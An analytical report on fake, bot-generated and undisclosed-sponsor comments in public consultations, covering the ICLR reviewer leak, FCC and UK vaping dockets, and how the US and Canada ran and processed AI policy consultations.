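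According to ICLR's timeline (2025), OpenReview fixed the bug that exposed reviewers' names about an hour after the first report. By the next morning, someone had posted comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers. The organisers found signs of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and third parties had harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. People might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so the organisers could not tell which scores were unaffected. They froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave every paper a new area chair.

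According to ICLR (2026), the threats and harassment left reviewers "feeling pressured to change their scores", and many of the cases involved people outside the research community. The conference banned offenders who belonged to that community and rejected their papers. It decided on 13,763 submissions, and the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years.

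That similarity suggests the repair worked, but it can't show how much the exposure affected reviewers, because the organisers had discarded the scores from the period in question. About four hours after learning that the names were circulating, they also stopped reviewers from editing their reviews. ICLR has not reported how many reviewers changed a score under pressure. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, since reviewers routinely change scores after reading authors' replies.

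The leak did less harm where reviewers had finished. ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, and its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on that reviewing as very minor. Nearly all its reviews were final, so only a few late ones could have changed. Reviewers could still face retaliation, and ACL, the association behind those conferences, threatened anyone who used the leaked names with rejection and bans of several years. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* called exploiting or sharing the leaked names a serious violation. ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025) promised that the conference would not tolerate harassment, as it began recruiting reviewers for 2026. If the leak made researchers less willing to review, the effect would show up in the share who declined to review for ICML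 2026.

The ICLR leak was probably worse than a policy of signed reviews, because the reviewers had written under a promise of confidentiality and their names came out while the results could still change. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trials knew beforehand that authors would see their names, and could decline. FOMC members knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years.

Reviewer anonymity had also caused problems at AI conferences. Investigations in 2024 and 2025 found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities on OpenReview. Authors could not spot them because only the organisers could see reviewers' names, and the organisers had not checked them well enough.

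## Audits of public comment dockets: fake names, bots and hidden sponsors

The fake reviewers on OpenReview got through because nobody had checked their names well enough. Government dockets have the same weakness, even though many of the names on them are public. Anyone can type a name into a comment form, and the agency seldom finds out whether that person exists, wrote the comment or is paid by someone with an interest in the rule. Prosecutors, auditors, journalists and academics have gone back and checked several dockets.

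### Net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging for faster delivery. In May 2021 New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that 18 million of the comments were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

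The campaign that Free Press cites as astroturfing, which large broadband companies funded, produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, all opposing the rules. A single college student filed another 7.7 million supporting the rules under invented names. Everybody else accounted for fewer than 2 million.

The broadband campaign hired lead generators, which are companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketers. These companies created the comments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that they reused real people's names and addresses. One set came from a data breach. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had broken no laws.

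Richard Pierce, a law professor, put the industry's spending at $8.2 million in a statement published with *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, while press accounts give $4.2 million. Each fake comment therefore cost between about 50 cents and a dollar. Planted comments should be most common where nobody checks contributors and one side has money to spend. The lack of checks probably mattered more than the money here, because a student produced nearly as many fake comments as the industry did.

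Some people found their own names on comments they had not written. "We were among those whose identities were misused", one group wrote to Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, asking him to investigate. A BuzzFeed News investigation followed in 2019, and the attorney general's findings echo it. BuzzFeed News also published *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. Complaints could not have exposed the student's comments, because nobody would have recognised the names on them as their own.

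Fake comments distort a tally even when the numbers of fakes on each side are nearly equal. If 75 per cent of the 4 million genuine commenters had supported the rules, adding 9.5 million fakes in favour and 8.5 million against would have cut support to 57 per cent, or 12.5 million out of 22 million. Fakes also make a docket harder to read. Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years, wrote that the flood often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for comments with relevant data.

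### Asking the people whose names appear

GAO surveyed people whose email addresses were on comments in a sample of rulemakings from 2013 to 2017, a more systematic approach than waiting for complaints. Depending on the agency, 48 to 87 per cent confirmed that they had made the comment and 5 to 30 per cent denied it. At the agency where only 48 per cent confirmed, at least 22 per cent must have done neither, since no agency's share of denials was above 30 per cent.

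These estimates have margins of error of up to 9 points, and the answers themselves can be wrong. People might have forgotten a comment they submitted several years earlier, or might not remember clicking a button on a campaign group's website as commenting on a federal rule. Such mistakes inflate the number of denials. On the other hand, a fraudster who supplied email accounts he controlled could have confirmed his own fake comments.

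The larger gap is that GAO could not ask anyone about most comments at eight of the ten agencies, because those comments had no email address. If an agency received 10,000 comments, 3,000 of them with addresses, and 30 per cent of the people at those addresses denied commenting, auditors would have evidence of about 900 false attributions but no information on whether the other 7,000 comments were genuine.

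The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of the Los Angeles region, received over 20,000 emails from a single campaign run through CiviClick, an advocacy platform. The agency asked 172 of the supposed senders about their emails. Five replied, and three of those said they had not sent one. CiviClick denies wrongdoing.

Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to estimate the share of emails that were false. Even if the five people who replied were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They may not have been typical, because a person who has never heard of a campaign has more reason to answer a puzzling message about it. The only firm conclusion is that at least 1.7 per cent of the 172 emails were false, if all three denials were accurate. That would be about 350 of the 20,000 if the 172 were a random sample.

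The low response rate is the main obstacle to a more precise estimate. About 200 replies would bring the margin of error down to 7 points, but if only 3 per cent of people answer, the regulator would have to contact almost 7,000 commenters. An agency could instead send every commenter an automatic confirmation message as soon as the comment is filed. People would still remember whether they had commented, and anyone whose name was used falsely could object before the agency counted the comment.

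### The UK vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government opened an eight-week consultation on raising the age of sale for tobacco and restricting vapes, including disposable ones. The government received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, as the work of bots. According to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the rejected responses contained data that did not fit the route a person takes through the online form. Many were duplicates sent at high frequency from a few IP addresses.

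In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*. They used a freedom-of-information request to find out what the rejected responses contained. None included any free text, and 90,833 answered only three questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). More than 99.9 per cent of those 90,833 opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and all of them cited social media as the way the respondent had learnt of the consultation.

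The rejected responses would have reversed the headline result.

| Responses counted | Supported restrictions on disposable vapes | Opposed them | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses only | 79.6% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| All responses | About 18% | 81.3% | Under 1% |

Based on the published percentages, about 26,800 of the accepted respondents answered this question, of whom roughly 21,300 supported restrictions and 4,800 opposed them. Adding the roughly 90,800 fake opponents raises the opposition to about 95,600 out of 117,600. About 16,500 fake opponents, less than a fifth of the number sent, would have been enough to erase the majority for restrictions, and a smaller batch sent slowly from more addresses might not have stood out.

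The outcome depended heavily on the government's judgement of which responses were real. If more than about 16,500 of the rejected responses had come from real people, opponents would have outnumbered supporters, so the department had to be right about at least four-fifths of the responses it rejected. Maani and Gilmore could not check this. The department first refused to release the responses because of the cost, then withheld metadata and demographic details under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, and finally gave them only the answers. It has not published its detection methods in detail.

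The pattern is strong evidence of automation, since more than 90,000 people would hardly all choose to answer only the same three questions. It is weaker evidence that no real people were behind the responses. A campaign website that collected supporters' clicks and used software to pass them to the government's form would also produce identical answers from a few IP addresses. On Regulations.gov this would be legitimate, because the site offers organisations a software connection for submitting comments in bulk. To find out whether real people were involved, an organiser would need to contact some of the supposed respondents or ask the campaign for its records.

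Nobody has established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore wrote that the scale and one-sidedness suggest a coordinated campaign and fit earlier evidence of tobacco industry efforts, but that they could not determine the source, the intent or any sponsorship. It is also unclear whether AI was involved. The *Guardian* called the senders AI bots, as did Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. However, the study doesn't identify the technology, and a simple script can tick boxes on a form.

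Because the department released only the answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the bots gave names. The government excluded the bot responses from its analysis, and Parliament later passed the ban on disposable vapes. The department told the *Guardian* that its controls had worked. They caught this batch, but Maani pointed out that "what we can't catch, we don't know about" and that future campaigns may be harder to detect.

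### A counter that anyone could turn up

Until September 2026, one person could raise the apparent interest in a US rule without writing extra comments. When a commenter attached a file on Regulations.gov, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity, and if so how many. The site accepted any number from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the docket's public count of comments received.

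Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing the loophole on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the comment count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Meanwhile, reporters were citing 500,000 comments on a proposal by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget agency, to change the rules for federal grants. The site showed 496,606 comments received, but the agency had posted 164,654. Marcum and Haddad put the true figure at a little over 164,000, which is very high for such a rule but only a third of the number reported.

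To see whether anyone else had used the loophole, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025, and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. Most matched closely. But a Federal Aviation Administration maintenance order for a single aircraft model, a type of document that usually draws a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule on how to pay royalties showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that someone had inflated these counts, but they could think of no other explanation.

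A gap between the number of comments received and the number posted does not prove manipulation, because agencies differ in what they post. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one representative letter for a whole campaign. After the loophole had closed, its rule on which waters federal law protects showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The posted comments included 47 of these letters, which probably account for much of the difference.

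The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on the afternoon of 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad dated the change to within three hours by comparing archived copies of the site's code. Six days later the agency relabelled the count as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. It did not correct old dockets, so the test docket still showed 1,037,743 comments in October.

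The question had a sensible purpose. In 2021 ACUS had suggested that agencies invite campaign organisers to file one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of identical ones, and that totals should still include every identical comment. Following both suggestions requires a count of the people behind each file, and Regulations.gov accepted the submitter's figure without checking it. Now that the question is gone, a petition with 50,000 genuine signatures should count as one submission. The new count is harder to fake, but it is a poorer measure of how many people took part. An agency that wanted a count that was hard to fake and also reflected participation would have to ask for the list of signatures and check a sample.

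### Why asking for names did not help

Most of these frauds used names. The table lists the details used to identify the supposed commenters in each case and the check that might have exposed the fraud at the time.

| Case | Identity given | Check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband campaign | Real people's names and addresses | Asking the people named |
| Student's comments | Invented names | Proof that each commenter exists, or a limit on filings by one user |
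| Emails through CiviClick (disputed) | Names of supposed senders | Asking the people named |
| UK vaping responses | Unknown | Screening for automated submissions |
| Regulations.gov counter | None needed, only a number | Asking for the signatures |

Requiring a name on every comment would have stopped none of these campaigns, because the people responsible could simply have typed one. It would also have kept out some honest commenters with reasons for privacy. Requiring names without verifying them therefore burdens the people who identify themselves truthfully. Publishing names does let victims find themselves on the docket. That helped to expose the industry's comments to the FCC, but only after the fraud had happened, and only because the names belonged to real people.

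AI-written comments weaken some of the other checks. Agencies use de-duplication software to group identical or nearly identical comments, but a sponsor can now have a language model word each comment differently. The UK health department caught the vaping bots partly because their answers were identical, but a more careful sender could have a model fill in the free-text boxes and vary the answers to other questions. ACUS warned in 2021 that agencies may struggle to distinguish computer-generated comments from human ones. Asking the named people whether they submitted the comments is more robust because it doesn't depend on the text.

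The known frauds were conspicuous because they involved millions of comments or came from a few IP addresses. They show that fabrication is possible and cheap, but not how common it is. GAO's survey comes closest to measuring that, but its data end in 2017, before people could use chatbots to write comments.

A comment that software wrote may still be useful. For example, a nurse with poor English might tell a chatbot what happens on her ward and file the text it writes, which would still describe her own experience. ACUS defines a comment as computer-generated if software produced its substance. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but an agency reading only the finished text can't tell where the substance came from.

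ACUS also allowed for agencies relying on comments they know to be computer-generated or falsely attributed, as long as they say so in the final rule. This is because agencies have a duty to consider what a comment contains, and a fake comment, like an unsigned one, can still make a point that anyone can check. Testimony is different because its value depends on who gives it. Nina Mendelson, another senior fellow of ACUS, argued that it should matter to an agency that a comment on disability access comes from a wheelchair user. If software invented the wheelchair user, the comment is not evidence of anyone's experience.

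### Real names and undisclosed money

An organisation can sign a comment with its real name and still mislead officials about why it wrote. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on US federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2015 with grants that companies' charitable foundations had made to non-profit organisations. Such grants are legal but hard for officials to trace.

"Hall of Mirrors: Corporate Philanthropy and Strategic Advocacy" found that shortly after a company donated to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on rules on which the company had also commented. When both commented on the same rule, the non-profit's comment was closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. The agency's discussion of the final rule was also more similar to the company's comments when the company's recent grantees had commented.

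Companies may simply give money to groups that already agree with them. The timing makes that less likely to be the whole explanation, but a company could still fund a sympathetic group just when a rule they both care about is coming up. Either way, the official reading the comments faces much the same problem, because she thinks she has two independent opinions.

Suppose a reader of the comments starts with even odds that a rule would do harm, and trusts each commenter to be right 70 per cent of the time. If a company says the rule would do harm, her probability rises to 70 per cent. If a non-profit that reached its view independently agrees, it rises to about 84 per cent. If the non-profit agreed because of a grant from the company, its comment adds no information, and her probability should stay at 70 per cent. But if she doesn't know about the grant, she will still raise it to 84 per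 cent. An identity check would not help her, because both names are genuine.

The vaping consultation included a compulsory question about links to the tobacco industry, because the UK is a party to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which obliges it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. In response, 307 respondents declared a link. The government summarised their views separately and did not take them into account when it decided what to do.

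Their answers differed most from everyone else's on cigarettes. Of those with declared links, 56 per cent opposed the new age of sale, compared with 32 per cent of all respondents. On disposable vapes, 64 per cent favoured restrictions, compared with 80 per cent overall. The question about links relied on honest declarations, however, and did not cover the vaping industry, which had the most obvious stake in disposable vapes. Maani and Gilmore recommended that future consultations add explicit questions about conflicts of interest.

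This kind of question intrudes less on privacy than a demand for names. A respondent could state that she works for a company the rule would bind, or that such a company funds her group, without publishing who she is. Respondents could still lie, so the organiser would need some way to check their answers.

### Whether volume changes anything

Sponsors who pay for millions of comments presumably expect the number to matter, but their belief isn't evidence that it does. May wrote that both sides in the net neutrality campaigns must have assumed that "winning" the comment battle would affect the outcome.

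The limited evidence suggests that agencies give less weight to mass comment campaigns than to detailed comments. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla et al., 2020) found the EPA less responsive to these campaigns than to longer, more technical comments. The legal duty to answer significant points also favors detailed comments, because a hundred thousand copies of a letter raise the same points as one copy.

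Pierce would go further and have agencies tell the public that the number of comments on each side does not and cannot count. He argued that mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments all come from the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a public vote. People who choose to comment are not a representative sample, so the share of comments on each side is a poor measure of public opinion even when every comment is real.

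Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a vote but thought that Pierce's conclusion went too far. The law invites "data, views, or arguments", and some rules turn on values as well as facts. She gave the example of the US Coast Guard, which in the early 2000s planned zones for live-fire weapons practice on the Great Lakes. It considered the plan justified and minimally risky but abandoned it after strong public resistance. She thought a large volume of comments should prompt an agency to investigate who is worried and why. She also objected to discounting people who use a campaign group's wording, since companies have lawyers draft their comments and nobody doubts that the views are the companies' own.

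The two positions can be reconciled. If an agency treats a large volume of comments as a reason to investigate further, a fake campaign wastes some of its time, and the agency may discover the fraud when it contacts the people concerned. But if it treats volume as a measure of support, a fake campaign can change the result. Fraud does the most damage to organisers who publish percentages. The UK government published percentages from its consultation and cited the "widespread support" in it when announcing the ban on disposable vapes.

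A large number of comments can also influence people outside the agency. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, an internal planning document for the broadband campaign said that the comments would provide "cover" for the FCC's proposed repeal. The campaign therefore aimed to make a decision the FCC already favoured look popular, which could work without changing any official's mind. Journalists who reported half a million comments on the grants rule were another outside audience. Balla and colleagues' comparison would miss these effects because it covers how an agency treats comments, not how legislators, reporters or judges see the decision afterwards.

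Genuine campaigns can also dominate a tally. When the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came through campaigns. The percentage of responses on each side would mainly have shown which side had organised better, whether or not each signature was real.

### How agencies and legislators have responded

ACUS adopted its nonbinding recommendations in June 2021, six weeks after the New York report. They treat mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments as separate problems but do not address how much weight an agency should give to the number of comments, which May, Pierce and Mendelson argued about in their separate statements.

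For mass comments, ACUS proposed a shared de-duplication tool and said agencies could post one example of identical comments if they explained this and counted the rest. It advised agencies to flag or separate comments they identify as computer-generated, and to use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting. It also said that people whose names appear on comments they did not send should be able to have the comments or their names removed, even after the deadline.

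This last measure helps real victims who look at the docket, but few people search federal dockets for their own names, and it would do nothing about invented ones. None of the 17 recommendations would have commenters disclose who funds them, so they would not have helped the official in the example above to spot a company's grantee.

GAO recommended that the agencies tell readers what the data can't show, and they did. The FCC published a guide explaining which details it verifies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division now state on their websites that they don't verify the identity information commenters give. These notices will help careful researchers, but not people who see only a headline figure.

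The Comment Integrity and Management Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives (2026), would require a check that the submitter is human and a label on each mass comment that both people and software can read. The labels would make it easier to see that 100,000 comments came from one campaign, but they would not show whether a sponsor paid for it. Comments whose wording was varied by a language model might also not be recognised as part of a campaign.

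ACUS has since returned to the subject with a new project on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI tools, according to *ACUS Update* (2026), a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog. In October 2026, ACUS published a request for comments on these practices, as Marcum and Paine note. The full conference is due to take up the project in December 2027 or June 2028.

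Bot Mutiny reports that Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, commenting on the vaping study, warned that measures against bots also deter some genuine respondents. None of these proposals removes that drawback of tighter screening. An agency can measure part of the effect by recording how many people start the form and give up at each step, and comparing the figures before and after it adds a check.

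## Identity rules in AI policy consultations

In 2025 the United States and Canada each asked the public what a national AI policy should contain, and each received more than 10,000 responses. The US government required a name on every response and published the responses. The Canadian government accepted responses without a name and removed names from those it published. Neither government described checking respondents' identities.

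### The US AI Action Plan

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited responses from 6 February to 15 March 2025 on behalf of the White House. People could send up to 15 pages by email or post, with one response per person or institution. Each response had to name the person or organisation submitting it and include a statement approving its publication. The notice described no way to check names or detect a second response from the same person. Anyone can open an email account under an invented name, so these responses were attributed but not verified.

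NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates, off-topic submissions and sensitive personal information. It did not say how many responses it removed, and the published file does not show how many people sent the same letter.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 responses (7.5 per cent of the total) from companies, non-profits, academics and public bodies. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI models, as did many organisations. The plan the White House released in July 2025 left copyright out.

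It is unclear whether named organisations had more influence on the plan than individuals did. The plan left out a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, which many organisations had requested, and gave priority to a campaign against "woke AI", which few of them had mentioned. Where the plan did match what organisations wanted, such as training for workers and more energy infrastructure, the administration may already have held the same view, since it had announced its aim of AI dominance before the consultation began.

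The rule on names may have influenced who responded. An illustrator who objects to AI training on her work risks little by signing her comment, while an AI company's employee who criticizes its safeguards under her own name could lose her job. This would be consistent with the large number of complaints from creators. But copyright might have dominated an anonymous consultation too, and nobody has counted how many employees of AI companies responded.

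### Canada's October 2025 consultation

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) ran a consultation on Canada's next AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. People could answer an online survey or email a free-form submission (Scassa, *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*). ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, the largest response in the ministry's history.

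Black (2025) wrote in *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right* that submissions could be anonymous, and the campaign group OpenMedia (2025) called the process "anonymous, opaque". But the political scientist Attard-Frost reported in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that respondents' names had been removed from the published data, so the ministry must have held some names. Most likely, people could give a name but did not have to. If so, the data mix confidential answers with anonymous ones, and readers can't tell which are which.

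People who wanted to sign their input could submit it in other ways. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, sent a signed letter with *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy* (2025), and the ministry received close to 300 policy papers, letters and other documents outside the survey.

The size of the consultation is a poor guide to how many people supported any one finding. The average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions, so a typical question received about 2,500 answers, from 22 per cent of participants. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that the ministry never said who held this view or how many people did.

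ISED's breakdown of respondents by sector, in which 35 per cent worked in information technology, probably describes only the people who responded for an organisation. The sector question asked about "your organization", and only 1,860 people answered it. About 17 per cent of participants, or roughly 1,900, responded for an organisation, and the other 83 per cent responded as individuals.

### Employees who write for themselves

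A truthful name and employer don't show whether the writer speaks for the employer. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to sort the US responses by type of author. The model filed a Microsoft engineer's comment under "Big Tech", and the researchers moved it to "Civil Society" because the engineer was giving a personal opinion. The US notice had asked people for their names, but not in what capacity they were writing.

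Canada asked participants whether they were responding for an organisation, and 17 per cent said they were. But 19 per cent called themselves business representatives, 4 per cent said they represented a government or regulator, and 3 per cent an industry association, which adds up to 26 per cent. If the percentages cover the same people, at least 9 per cent, or about 1,000 participants, described themselves as representatives but responded as individuals.

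Some respondents who mentioned their jobs were presumably giving private opinions and adding context. Others may have been putting an employer's case in their own words. A question about whether anyone had asked or paid the respondent to take part would help separate the two groups.

### Whether anyone faked Canadian answers

Black, who runs the digital policy group GoodBot, argued that because submissions could be anonymous, any AI company could "easily generate countless fraudulent submissions" while posing as Canadian consumers. But she did not want the government to publish everyone's name. She said whistleblowers, industry insiders and vulnerable groups have legitimate reasons for privacy, and asked for "privacy-respecting validation measures" even for submissions published without a name. She also wanted the government to sort submissions by contributor type and sector.

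Black identified a weakness, not a fraud, and no fabricated submission has come to light. This is little reassurance, because the people who studied the results mostly looked at how the ministry had summarised them. ISED wrote that it used language models to "clean" the answers, but did not describe screening for bots or for multiple answers from one person. The UK health department found the fake responses to its vaping consultation because it screened for them.

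The content of the answers doesn't settle whether a company faked some of them, either. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* searched the published data for keywords and found economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and harms in 34.6 per cent. Fake entries could have produced this near tie by hiding a clear lead for harms. If 1,000 of 11,300 entries were planted, and all of them mentioned benefits and none mentioned harms, then 29 per cent of the genuine entries would mention benefits and 38 per cent harms.

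Keywords are also a rough measure of opinion. BetaKit counted words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as possible signs of concern, but a respondent could use "privacy" to complain that privacy rules go too far. The survey asked how research could stay "ethically grounded". It also asked about talent, industry and investment, words that later ranked among the most common, so some respondents were probably repeating the questions.

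Anyone can search the public data for near-identical passages. Auditors in the United States asked the supposed authors of comments whether they had written them, but outsiders can't do that here because the published file has no names or addresses. Only the ministry could, and only for people who left contact details.

### Recognising people without their names

Attard-Frost warned that the Canadian file still contains demographic data, descriptions of people's jobs and employers, and personal anecdotes. Some groups in the ministry's figures are small, including four participants who said they were under 18. Of the 3,132 people who gave their organisation's location, about two (0.06 per cent) chose the Northwest Territories and about five (0.16 per cent) chose Yukon. Anyone who knows the AI businesses in the Northwest Territories could probably guess who the two were.

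The safety researcher's risk comes mostly from the free text, where a description of her employer's tests could identify her. The ministry could have merged small categories and asked respondents to mark passages that it should not publish. Merging categories would make it harder for outsiders to check whether views differed by region, so organisers have to choose between stronger anonymity and easier checking.

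Respondents also could not refuse to have language models process their answers, according to Attard-Frost, and the ministry did not say whether their data had left Canada or been used to train a model. Three of the four models the ministry used came from US companies. Respondents who accepted that officials would read their answers had not necessarily agreed to share them with the AI companies they were writing about.

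### Sorting responses with language models

ISED first ran the answers through survey software that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment, then used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to assign each answer to a theme and subtheme. Staff reviewed the results at several stages to make sure at least 90 per cent of answers went into the right category. The ministry took some of its summary's wording directly from the models' output. It says this saved months, but it did not publish the prompts or explain how it measured success.

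An accuracy of 90 per cent is good enough for common themes but can distort the count for rare ones. Suppose that 50 of 2,500 answers raise an unusual concern. The models would miss five of them and misfile 245 of the other 2,450. If the misfiled answers were spread evenly over 20 themes, about 12 would be counted under the unusual concern, bringing its total to about 57, a fifth of them wrong. If a third of the misfiled answers were counted there, the total would be about 127, more than twice the true number. An insider's warning is likely to be a rare theme, so organisers should have people read every answer that the models assign to a rare theme.

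Carvão and colleagues had a similar task but published their full prompt and the data they extracted. They asked two models to label each US response by author type and by one of six outlooks on AI, such as "Accelerationist" and "Safety Advocate". The models agreed on author type about 99 per cent of the time and on outlook about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the cheaper model for the full analysis.

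The 99 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because 9,318 of the 9,583 responses in the final data belonged to "Civil Society", a category that included individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector. A program that put every response in that category would have been right 97 per cent of the time. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as treating an engineer's private opinion as her employer's.

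The published prompt lets readers see choices that would otherwise be hidden. None of the six outlooks is about copyright, the issue that nearly all individuals raised, so the model had to put those comments under another heading, usually one about the public interest if it followed its instructions. The researchers also told the model to discard comments without a substantive opinion on policy. It removed 485, including one that rejected any place for AI in America's future, which is a blunt opinion but still one about policy. Such a filter favours people who write like policy professionals.

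Carvão and colleagues let the model use file names, which often contained the author's name, to identify who wrote each response. This makes sense for identifying organisations, but the same model also judged the author's outlook. Reviewers rated the same finance paper much more highly when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, and a model might classify the same paragraph differently under "OpenAI" than under an unknown name. An organiser could avoid this by having one model identify the author and another classify the text without seeing the name.

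### Experts whose names were public

Alongside the survey, the Canadian government appointed a task force of 28 people, who wrote 32 reports. It published the reports and listed the members with their jobs, so these contributions were attributed. ISED used the same language models to summarise the reports.

For *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Geist fed all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the ministry's summary. He concluded that the ministry had consistently softened the experts' advice. Many experts had argued that Canada is good at research and bad at turning it into products, but the summary presented every topic as equally urgent. Some experts had warned that broad regulation would slow adoption, but the summary treated trust and safety as settled.

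Geist had asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement, so they were bound to find more disagreement than a summary of common themes would. But Jaxson Khan, a former ministry adviser who had read some of the reports, reached a similar conclusion. He wrote that the experts' diagnosis was "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", BetaKit reported. Yunusov told Digital Journal that open-source software came up repeatedly in the experts' reports but hardly at all in the summary.

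Publishing names also let outsiders examine the experts' interests. Black complained that many members who did not work in industry received substantial funding from large AI companies and Silicon Valley foundations, though she gave no figures. The list shows that one member was the chief AI officer of Cohere, whose model helped summarise the task force's reports. Nothing suggests that this affected the summary, but outsiders could not have raised the question if the members had been anonymous.

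Scassa, a legal scholar, argued that such criticism was possible only because the ministry had published the reports and raw survey data at once, and that other consultations should do the same. Geist wrote that the government had not posted the survey responses. However, the ministry's summary directed readers to the data, which BetaKit analysed.

### The people who stayed away

Some Canadians refused to take part. The *Open letter on Canada's AI strategy* (2025), signed by more than 150 people and organisations, asked the government to extend the deadline to February 2026, rebalance the task force and rewrite the survey, which the signatories considered biased. OpenMedia boycotted the survey and sent the minister the results of its own, which had 3,020 responses. OpenMedia quoted supporters by initial, surname and province.

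The boycott makes the survey a less accurate guide to opinion, and readers can't see its effect in a file without names. They know only because of a signed letter that some of the government's strongest critics are missing. A poll of a random sample would reduce this problem, but an open consultation can't.

Several signatories set up a rival People's Consultation on AI. According to Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026), the organisers would publish submissions on a website and share them with the government. The consultation drew 65 submissions (Future of Good, *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*). Publication may have put some people off, but the government's consultation also had far more publicity and a survey that took less effort than writing a submission.

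When Canada consulted again in 2026, on transparency about AI, it allowed two months instead of one. Miller Thomson (2026), a law firm, describes the options as an "anonymous online survey" or a written submission. The government said it might again use AI to process the answers, according to BetaKit's *Have thoughts on AI transparency?*

ISED's discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026) makes a case for confidentiality in AI accident reporting. Companies that report an accident risk lawsuits and bad publicity, so they have a strong incentive to stay silent. The paper cites aviation, where voluntary, confidential reporting protects people from most liability and has improved safety. An employee answering a consultation faces a similar deterrent, but officials can ask her for more detail only if her response is confidential rather than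 anonymous.

### Europe, India and the United Kingdom

The European Commission lets people who answer its public consultations choose whether it publishes their names. If an individual chooses anonymity, the Commission publishes her answer with her country and type of respondent. If someone answering for an organisation chooses anonymity, the Commission withholds her name but publishes the organisation's. This fits the argument that a company needs less privacy than its employees do. Respondents need an online account, so the Commission usually holds an email address, and unnamed answers are then confidential rather than anonymous.

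The EU used a different process for its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. Independent chairs led four working groups, collected comments on successive drafts and published the final code in July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access.

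The Act allows the EU's AI Office to invite model providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics may "support the process". There is a practical reason for this difference, since a code that no developer signs would achieve little. But a list of 1,000 participants could give readers a false impression of equal influence. To judge whether the process was captured, they would need to know who attended which meetings and how the draft changed afterwards.

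India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has gone furthest towards confidentiality. In January 2025 it consulted on draft rules under its data protection law, which also cover personal data used in AI systems, and promised not to disclose submissions so that people could comment freely. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, has long pressed the ministry to publish the submissions it receives. Blanket secrecy protects both an employee who criticises her company and the company when it lobbies for a weaker rule, and it prevents rivals and campaigners from answering the company's arguments. The EU's distinction between individuals and organisations would protect the employee without hiding the company.

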